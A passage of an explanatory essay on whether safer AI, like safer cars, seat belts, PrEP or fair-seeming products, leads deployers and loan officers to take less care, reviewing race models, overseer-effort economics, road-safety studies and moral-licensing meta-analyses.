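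*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which firms buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. If both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, cheaper computing makes identical firms less safe when a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1%, and safer when it reduces safety by less. Subsidizing a single firm so heavily that it no longer has to worry about rivals can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, but a smaller subsidy can do harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how a race changes with what rivals know about each other. In its model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close together cut safety drastically.

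*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a race between three labs. If each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% reduces it to 53.6%, while a common limit on the pace of research, which removes the reason to hurry, reduces it to 4.1%.

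### When safety makes restraint cheaper

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm at or below the threshold creates no risk. Once either firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing with the threshold.

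Faster progress in safety favours pacing. Let d be the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. If both pace themselves, profits grow at only g × d, which is slower by (1 − g) × d. For two firms that start level at the threshold, pacing beats racing when the constant rate of disaster from racing exceeds this difference. With a made-up d of 10% a year, the rate of disaster has to exceed 5% a year when g is 0.5, but only 2% when g is 0.8.

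Trammell's model and Fudenberg and Koh's reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what safety work does. In Trammell's model, it makes every additional step less dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it sets a threshold below which progress is entirely safe, so firms have less to gain from going beyond it. This resembles the kind of safety work Trammell recommends. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, both firms still race at some levels of danger because each expects the other to.

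Deployers can also make AI safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that use an AI bear some of the costs when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), however, models one company that makes a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it to a particular field, and finds that weak rules aimed only at the second can make the final product less safe. This is a reason for regulators not to require a little checking from lenders while requiring none from vendors.

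### The person who checks

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker. The loan officer has a different problem, because reading files takes effort and most of the files are fine. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models her situation with an AI that makes a mistake with probability p. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which determines her chance of catching a mistake if there is one. Her employer can see whether the final answers are right, but not how hard she worked.

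Suppose the employer pays her R for each correct answer. Effort raises her pay only when the AI has made a mistake, so the benefit of effort is proportional to R × p. If her chance of catching a mistake equals e, and effort costs her e²/2, she chooses

e = R × p.

To get an effort of one half, the employer has to pay 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 at 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the amount required grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, even with cleverer bonuses or random spot checks. It may grow more slowly than in this example.

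These models build on work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation that finds a better AI harder to oversee may sensibly delay adopting it, do without human checks and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

Loan officers don't work only for bonuses, but an officer who cares about the applicants faces much the same trade-off, because reading a file helps an applicant only if the AI has got it wrong.

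This makes it possible to derive the officers' drop in effort instead of assuming it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions are harmful, and that the AI's values cover 80 of them but not the 20 that involve carers. With R at 5, officers choose an effort of 0.5, so they miss 50 harmful decisions, 10 of which involve carers. The vendor then improves the AI's values so that they prevent 72 of the 80 covered cases. That leaves 28 harmful decisions, so officers reduce their effort to 0.14. About 24 harmful decisions now get through, half as many as before, but 17 of them involve carers, up from 10.

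Bastani and Cachon find that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. This is another reason to tell officers which cases the values cover. Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes in a small share of the files and paying the checker a bonus for each one caught. The checker's effort then depends on the bonus and on how often the employer plants mistakes, rather than on how often the AI errs. But an employer can only plant mistakes it has thought of, and the lender in the example had never thought about carers.

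In other recent models, too, checking can decline without anyone being lazy or biased. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a rational worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. If the worker has less at stake than the employer, the quality of the work can fall after the AI arrives. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows that when an AI is unreliable, the effort people withdraw can outweigh the help they get. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a result by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors may never find out whether a machine is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough.

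### Who prospers when some people use moral AI

Ao and Wu model how demand for moral AI changes over time. People in the model meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. The table shows the first person's earnings, using Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers.

| | Other person cooperates | Other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| First person cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First person defects | 5 | 1 |

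Selfish people care only about these earnings, so they always defect if they can. Conditional cooperators get 3 extra units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by exploiting a cooperator. Nobody can see which type the other person is.

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators. Without AI, if all of them cooperate, one of them can expect 6x from cooperating and 5x + (1 − x) from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when

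6x ≥ 5x + (1 − x), or x ≥ 1/2.

If conditional cooperators are less than half the population, they all defect to protect themselves.

When people act through AI agents, a moral AI can only cooperate, an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect, and each side sees which kind the other is using. Suppose a conditional cooperator is the first to adopt moral AI. She gets 6 instead of 1 when she meets another conditional cooperator, who sees her commitment and cooperates too, and 0 instead of 1 when she meets a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, she gains on average when 5x is greater than 1 − x, which means x must be above 1/6. When x is between 1/6 and 1/2, moral AI therefore creates cooperation that would not exist without it.

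Moral AI also gives selfish people someone to exploit. If the share of conditional cooperators in the population, x, is 0.3, 53% of them use moral AI. The others keep their discretion and cooperate only with people who have given theirs up. Selfish people earn 1.64 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.10. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings gradually becomes more common, so x falls, and moral AI becomes less worthwhile because its users meet fewer cooperators. When x reaches 0.2, only 20% of the remaining conditional cooperators use it, and at 1/6 nobody does, so everyone defects again. Without AI, both types would have earned 1 from the start, and conditional cooperators would still be 30% of the population.

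Making the moral AI less visible slows this process. If people can see each other's AI only half the time, demand for moral AI ends when x is still 1/3. Making the AI slightly unreliable speeds the process up. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, users can occasionally defect while others still trust them, so moral AI stays attractive until x falls to about 0.155.

A right to refuse can change the outcome. Suppose people can see the other side's AI and then walk away with a payoff of more than 0 but less than 3. Everyone, including the selfish, could then use moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. They would all earn 3, so neither type would have an advantage over the other. Ao and Wu also find outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage despite the right to refuse, and their assumptions don't determine which outcome will occur.

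Each person's preferences stay fixed in this process, so a loan officer who stops reading refusals is not an example of it. A closer example is a lender whose AI always negotiates honestly with brokers whose AIs bluff. The lender may lose money and eventually switch to a less scrupulous AI, however vigilant its staff have been.

### How large the effect might be

Together, these models show that sensible people can offset all of a safety gain, or more, when they are holding back a good deal, when the improvement makes riskier uses attractive, and when they have time to adjust. The models can't be used to predict how large the offset will be for a particular AI, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Trammell declined to guess whether the effect is large for AI, and thought it is probably only partial in most fields. Gan describes the numbers in the race between three labs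 as a scenario, with several taken from another group's worked example.

People may also respond to things that are not in the equations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants compete under three levels of risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going rather than on how risky those choices were. If lenders behaved like this, a safer AI would not make them much more reckless, but a rival's success might. The experiment is weak evidence about lenders, because they are not playing a short game against one another.

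Peltzman's 1975 study of cars, the best-known attempt to measure an offset, could use accident records. For an AI that decides loans, a researcher would first need to know which decisions the lender leaves to its officers because it worries about fairness, and then how many of those it would hand over to the AI if the vendor's test results improved.

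## What happened to human care when other technologies became safer

From the mid-1960s, American rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated how many lives these rules had saved. He measured how the road death rate had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors before the rules, then used this to project the rate without them. His data ran from 1947 to 1972, according to *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006). The actual death rate was no lower than the projected one. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result in which Peltzman had most confidence, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He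 also found more accidents that damaged only property, and a shift in deaths from drivers to pedestrians.

Peltzman concluded that people in safer cars drove less carefully. He inferred this from the gap between a projected count and the actual one, without observing any drivers, so an error in the projection would look just like a change in behaviour. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, with some variables chosen arbitrarily and important factors missing. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

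Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offsetting after extending the series to 1981 and allowing for factors such as car weight and lorry traffic. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose somewhat, but much less than deaths inside cars fell.

Peltzman has since accepted much of the criticism. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still thinks any safety rule provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the debate is about how much.

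### Seat-belt laws and the people outside the car

A seat belt protects only the person wearing it. Several early studies found that more pedestrians and cyclists died after seat-belt laws, and careless driving is a plausible reason. Harvey and Durbin's study of Britain's 1983 law, as described by Vrolix, found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, Evans and Graham estimated that such laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. In states with weaker enforcement, they found 8.7% more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists.

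Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), identified a flaw in studies that compare belt use with deaths. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts change nobody's driving. They avoided this problem by studying changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws, which states adopted at different times for reasons largely unrelated to how dangerous their roads were that year. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they needed another reason to stop the car. Higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

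*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. The stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and again most estimates showed no effect on anyone else. But three of the four versions that gave populous states more weight showed more deaths outside cars where a state had moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter one.

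Even on the higher estimates, seat-belt laws prevent far more deaths than they cause. Cohen and Einav's data include roughly 35,000 deaths a year among people in cars and 5,000 among other people. An 8% fall in the first group would mean 2,800 fewer deaths, and a 10% rise in the second would mean 500 more. But those 500 people would have gained nothing from the belts. Something similar could happen at our lender if its model protected thousands of applicants from ethnic discrimination while its officers overlooked a few hundred carers. A total would not show the harm to the carers, and neither would a study too small to detect it.

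Two experiments observed how drivers behaved with and without seat belts. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts, and those who started without a belt sped up once they buckled up. Janssen asked Dutch drivers who never wore belts to wear them on a motorway. They drove faster, and in a follow-up they were still driving faster and following other cars more closely. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* recounts both experiments. Its author, who took part in the go-kart study, believes that people do take more risks when they are protected, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the protection. The drivers in both experiments had just felt the difference between being belted and unbelted. Someone who has always worn a belt doesn't have that contrast to react to, and the same may be true of a loan officer who has never worked without an AI model.

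### The Munich taxis

The best field experiment on roads tested anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so a driver can still steer while braking hard. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then measured driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

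Vrolix reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone else to brake or swerve. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers offset the extra safety. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, which is close to the decline in vigilance that people fear a well-behaved AI will cause.

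The study comes close to the direct test of built-in values described earlier, but the brakes changed both how the car handled and how safe the driver felt, so it can't separate the two effects. Taxi drivers also earn more by driving faster. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis in Oslo on the way to the airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without them.

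Other effects in crash records are easily mistaken for compensation. In Vrolix's account of an American study by Evans and Gerrish, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This increase is probably because the drivers behind had ordinary brakes and couldn't stop as quickly, so it would happen even if nobody drove any differently.

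Another study, by Farmer and colleagues, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed people outside them and more that killed their own occupants. This is the reverse of what Peltzman found. Better brakes help a driver steer round a pedestrian, whereas a seat belt does nothing for the pedestrian. Traynor (2003), in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, likewise argues that rules designed to prevent accidents reduce the harm to others. Built-in values are more like brakes, since a model that won't discriminate protects the loan applicant. A vendor's promise to pay the lender's fines would be more like a seat belt, and might be the more dangerous of the two reassurances.

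### Racing drivers and cyclists

Stock car racing removes many of the differences that complicate road statistics, because the cars are similar, the drivers are all experts and the safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the main American series. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports their main estimate, that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If accidents rose in the same proportion, injuries to drivers would fall to about 92% of the old number (0.90 × 1.02), so the drivers would keep roughly four-fifths of the safety gain.

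Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found strong evidence that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Their data cover the introduction of a device that restrains the driver's head and neck, according to Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). If accidents rose by 2%, spectators and mechanics would face the added risk with no extra protection.

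Formula One is a more extreme case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers take risks for a living and lose to rivals who take more, so these results are probably near the upper end of how much people offset safety improvements by taking more risk. A lender in a price war might be more like a racing team than a commuter is, but most of its staff would gain little from a risky decision.

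Research on bicycle helmets suggests that a sense of safety could also affect decisions unrelated to the equipment. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although they faced no danger that a helmet could protect against. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind.

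If that is right, labelling a lending model "fair" could make a manager bolder about debt collection. However, a laboratory score is very different from a decision at work, and the evidence about helmets is mixed even on the road. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports that one study found helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with them but women didn't. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that helmets reduced injuries and found only limited evidence of any harmful effect.

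### When the machine does part of the watching

A driver using brakes still has to watch the road. Adaptive cruise control takes over some of that work by adjusting the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, so it is a closer comparison than brakes to what an AI model does for a loan officer.

Vrolix describes several experiments from before 2006. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers came upon a stationary queue that the system couldn't detect. Drivers using the system braked too late and hit the queue more often than those without it, even though the researchers had told them about its limits. In another simulator study, by Stanton and colleagues, the system failed and four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a test track to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With the system running, they responded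 within a safe time about a third less often.

Later cars can also steer. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent volunteers such cars for a month. By the end, drivers using automated steering and speed control together were more than twice as likely as at the start to take their hands off the wheel or attend to something else. In 2024 the institute reported that drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot soon learned to satisfy its attention reminders while still doing other things. Loan officers required to click a box saying "I have reviewed this file" would probably also learn to click it without giving the file their full attention.

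This is automation complacency, and it occurred without anyone telling the drivers that the car was ethical. Any effect of an AI's visible values would therefore be additional.

Nilsson's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that telling officers which harms the model covers would help. Her drivers knew the system's limits and still failed to recognise when those limits mattered. However, a driver has only a second or two to recognise this, and an officer usually has longer.

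### Medicine, where the fear was often exaggerated

The nearest medical parallel to an AI whose values cover some harms and not others is pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a course of drugs that protects against HIV but not against the other infections that condoms help prevent. A 2018 systematic review by Traeger and colleagues pooled 17 studies of gay and bisexual men who knew they were taking the drugs. Most of the studies that measured sex without condoms found an increase, and diagnoses of rectal chlamydia rose. The users stayed well protected against HIV, so the harm came from an infection that PrEP doesn't prevent. Some of the rise in diagnoses may reflect the regular testing that comes with a prescription, which detects infections that would otherwise be missed.

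*Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of research on the subject, argues against using the term "risk compensation" here. It distinguishes compensation, in which people accept a certain level of risk in return for some benefit, from disinhibition, in which they stop caring about the risk, as a drunk person might. The distinction matters when judging people who take less care, because a man who gives up condoms when his risk of HIV falls may have thought carefully about it, and so may an officer who relies on the model to guard against ethnic discrimination.

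Some parents also feared that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would encourage them to have sex earlier or less safely. *Tempest in a Teapot* (2016), a systematic review by Kasting and colleagues, found no study in which vaccinated people behaved more riskily or had more infections afterwards. Presumably few teenagers had been abstaining for fear of cervical cancer, so the vaccine gave them little reason to change their behavior.

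When the coronavirus pandemic began, critics of face masks said that wearers would stop keeping their distance or washing their hands. According to *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, more than 160 governments later required or recommended masks. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people do stand closer to someone in a mask, but concluded that this compensation is "at best partial".

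An article published by COSSA (2023), an American association for the social sciences, reports the opposite pattern in people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it. They kept a greater distance from others than people without masks did. Cautious people are more likely to do both, so this doesn't show that masks made anyone more careful. The same article describes a more persuasive workplace study. Delivery drivers at one store helped set a target of stopping completely at 80% of junctions, while managers at another store imposed the same target. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped choose it also began to use their indicators and seat belts more. Loan officers who helped decide what a model should refuse might likewise become more alert to unfairness elsewhere, while officers who were just given the model might not.

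### Four conditions, applied to an AI

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence and proposed four conditions for compensation. People must notice the safety measure, and it must affect them, physically or in how they feel. They must have a motive to behave differently and enough control over the situation to do so. He thought compensation was unlikely if any of these conditions was missing.

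*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, whereas shatterproof windscreens don't, because drivers never feel the windscreen working. An AI's values are easy to notice, like better brakes, when a vendor advertises them or the model refuses a request in front of the user. A filter that silently blocks bad requests is more like the windscreen. Hiding a model's values would therefore keep deployers from becoming less careful, but they need to know what the model can't do.

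What people notice may also be a poor guide to how safe they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers worried about bias but measured how ill people were by how much their treatment had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same condition, so the model underestimated their needs.

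Whether the model's values affect the officer depends on her job. If she used to spend an hour a day catching discriminatory refusals, she will notice that they have stopped. A colleague who never caught any will know about the change only from the brochure. But Hedlund's argument might require only an effect on an officer's feelings, and being told that a model is fair could have that effect.

The officer's motive is usually to save time. Reading files is tiring, and her manager may reward speed, so the condition probably holds in most offices. The motive would be weaker for an officer who likes talking to applicants or fears being named in a lawsuit. Managers also want to cut the wage bill.

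The officer and the lender differ most in how much they control. The officer can't decide to use the model for mortgages, and she may not be able to choose how many files she reads, but nobody can force her to pay attention to the file on her screen. The lender can change almost everything, including the number of officers, unless a regulator prevents it. Hedlund's conditions therefore suggest that deployers have more room than overseers to use an AI in riskier ways, though people at every level can stop paying attention.

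The conditions are a checklist drawn from road safety. They can't be used to predict how large an effect will be, and they can be misleading, as with airbags. A driver doesn't feel an airbag until she crashes, so she shouldn't compensate for it, and Vrolix cites several studies that support this. But Peterson and colleagues found in two of four yearly comparisons that injury claims for some American models rose, relative to other cars, after manufacturers fitted airbags.

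### How far the critics are right

Some of the hostility to risk compensation is aimed at a stronger theory from the psychologist Gerald Wilde. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. On this theory, safety equipment achieves nothing in the long run unless it also changes the target. His favourite example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply while drivers were nervous, then returned to their old level within about a year.

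Sweden shows that frightened people are careful for a while, which is a much weaker claim than Wilde's. Vrolix notes that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target levels of risk or how a researcher could measure them. His theory can therefore fit almost any result, because one can always suppose that the target has changed. If he were right, seat-belt laws should have saved nobody in the long run, but they have saved lives for decades.

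Critics complain that opponents of safety measures use the idea of risk compensation to resist protection that works. Fear that a cancer vaccine would encourage promiscuity was a reason for withholding it, and the fear proved unfounded. Peltzman himself says it is "ridiculous" to think he opposes seat belts. A developer who left out an AI's refusals in order to keep loan officers alert would be making the same mistake, exposing applicants to certain harm for vigilance that might not develop.

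Drivers seem to offset part of the safety gain from better cars, but how much they offset varies a great deal. People drive differently when a car handles better, and those with something to gain from speed change their driving most. A complete offset is rare outside races and the Munich taxis, and in Munich the number of crashes was probably too small to rule out a modest safety benefit. The evidence for harm to bystanders is weaker than Peltzman thought, though nobody has ruled out such harm.

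### When somebody else bears the harm

In nearly all of these cases, the person who relaxes is also in danger. A driver who trusts his brakes too much may die, but when a loan officer trusts a model too much, the applicant bears the loss. Risk compensation could therefore be smaller for the loan officer, because she was never afraid for herself. It could also be harder to reverse, because she will not get hurt and learn from it.

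Organisations have sometimes relaxed about other people's safety in this way. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under commercial pressure, cut back safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. The company told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. Pilots didn't know that the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A lender would be reasoning like Boeing if it relied on fairness tests that a vendor had run on someone else's customers. At Boeing, though, commercial pressure may have mattered more than any feeling of safety.

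Climate engineering is a closer experimental parallel. Scientists have proposed spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics worry that people who hear of such a remedy will care less about cutting emissions. Most of the resulting damage would fall on other people, many not yet born, so the concern is moral effort more than personal caution.

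In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested whether people do less to reduce emissions after learning about a proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles in the atmosphere. They gave more than 650 participants in Germany the chance to spend money on carbon offsets, and told some of them about the proposal first. Those participants spent more on offsets than the others. They seem to have found the proposal alarming and taken it as a sign of how serious climate change was.

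Campbell-Arvai and colleagues got a different result in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), an online experiment with 984 American adults. Reading about some methods of removing carbon dioxide made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives, and in some cases an opposite effect partly offset it.

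One experiment measured a purchase and the other an opinion, so they don't strictly contradict each other. They suggest that the response depends on whether a remedy makes the problem look solved or serious. If a vendor tells a lender that its model is fair, loan officers may conclude that discrimination is no longer their concern. They may instead start looking for carers among the refusals if the vendor explains that earlier versions turned carers down and that the current one may still do so. But neither experiment followed anyone for months or involved people whose job was to catch mistakes.

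## Whether a record of good conduct excuses later lapses

A manager who buys a lending model known for its fairness may feel that she has done something good. Psychologists have tested whether this feeling makes people behave worse afterwards, an effect called moral licensing, and they explain it in two ways. According to the credits account, people feel that a good deed earns them the right to do a bad one. The manager knows that a new way of collecting debts is harsh, but feels entitled to approve it because of the good she has done. According to the credentials account, a good record makes a doubtful act look innocent. The manager sees that many of the applicants refused are carers, but puts this down to chance because she believes a lender that cares this much about fairness is unlikely to discriminate. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, argue that good deeds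 make people confident that they are moral, so they can do something dubious without fear of feeling heartless or selfish.

Credits and credentials would weaken different parts of moral vigilance. Someone who relies on credits notices the problem and lets it pass, while someone with credentials may not see a problem at all. The second is probably worse for the carers, since nobody at the lender would then know about them.

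### The original experiments

The first study in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) involved 200 Princeton students. Some judged whether five statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for example that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a comparison group saw no statements. All the students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen, and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better. On the seven-point scale, 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for a man.

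Students who read about "most women" rejected about four of the five statements, compared with two and a half in the "some women" group. The men among them then gave the job an average rating of 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had read about "some women" and 4.6 for men who had read nothing. Women's ratings hardly differed. Another 39 men read the statements and rated only how ambiguous they were. This had no effect on their answers, so the effect seems to have come from rejecting the statements.

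In the next experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The clearly best applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for others. The students then rated either the cement job or a post in a police force where some officers told racist jokes. Those whose best applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned more towards a man or a white person for the new job, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students.

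Choosing the star applicant revealed almost nothing about a student's attitudes, because rejecting someone so strong would have been foolish. A lender could presumably gain a credential just as easily by buying a fair model that was also the most accurate one on the market.

Monin and Miller also tested whether credentials work only when the person watching the later choice knows about them. They had some students do the police task for a second experimenter, who supposedly would not see their earlier choice. These students favoured a white officer about as much as those who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly protect people's self-image. This experiment had only 30 participants in three groups.

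In all three experiments, the groups differed by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and the students were only giving opinions about imaginary jobs.

### How much of the effect is left

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies and estimated that people who had first done something moral then behaved worse than the comparison group, on average, by 0.31 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one who did the good deed will behave worse about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

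They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Journals prefer positive results, so studies that found nothing may never appear, and an average of the published work can be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They first cleaned up the data. An earlier team had entered one effect twice, both times as more than 3 instead of about 0.5, because the original article had mislabelled its figures. The cleanup left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

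Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections for publication bias. The first uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. It gave −0.05, or practically no effect. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, and gave 0.18. Both methods can be inaccurate, and Kuper and Bott thought 0.18 might still be too high. Values between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both results.

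Large replications are consistent with this. Kuper and Bott cite two sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found no licensing, and a third, with 3,134 participants, that found an effect of 0.15. A study needs about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Monin and Miller's third experiment had about ten per group.

A newer analysis suggests that the average hides how much the effect depends on being watched. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 when participants knew that someone would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correction for publication bias, the figures were 0.51 and −0.01. Rotella and colleagues think that people relax once they have shown others that they are good, because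 keeping a reputation takes less effort than earning one.

| Estimate | Effect size | Times in 100 that the person with the good deed behaves worse |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59 |
| Largest replication | 0.15 | 54 |
| Kuper and Bott, higher correction | 0.18 | 55 |
| Kuper and Bott, lower correction | −0.05 | 49 |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed, corrected | 0.51 | 64 |
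| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved, corrected | −0.01 | 50 |

The figure for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79. Studies with and without observers may also have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern would explain why online replications so often fail. Rotella and colleagues found an effect of 0.30 in face-to-face experiments and 0.07 online. The pattern conflicts with Monin and Miller's result for a new audience, but I would give more weight to the larger body of data.

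If moral licensing depends on reputation, it is a greater risk among managers than among loan officers, because an officer reading files alone has no one to impress. A manager might tell the board about buying a fair model and, a month later, ask the same board to approve harsher debt collection.

Licensing may also depend on what people do next. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants and found that a good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad. Approving a cruel policy is doing something bad. Reading fewer refusals is closer to failing to do something good, so the licensing experiments give less reason to expect it.

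The data don't show whether credits or credentials are responsible. Credentials should help most when the later act is ambiguous, and when it concerns the same subject as the good deed. A record of fairness to women makes a doubtful decision about a woman look better, but does little for a false expense claim. Rotella and colleagues found that neither ambiguity nor a shared subject made a detectable difference.

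### When an employer does the good deed

In these experiments the participants did the good deed themselves. A lender's staff would be relying on the conduct of a machine that somebody else built, so it is more useful to look at how workers behave when they know their company does good.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired people online to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the money without finishing, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some learned that the firm would give money to UNICEF's education programmes. In the published version, with more than 1,500 workers, 24% more workers cheated when the firm gave to charity. In an earlier version, with more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20%.

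The wording of the message seems to have been crucial. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, cheating was most common when the firm said it was donating on the workers' behalf, with 30% more cheaters than in the comparison group. In a second experiment, the firm cut wages to give more to charity, and cheating rose by 25% when it redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when it redirected 29%. These workers were also earning less, which is itself a reason to cheat.

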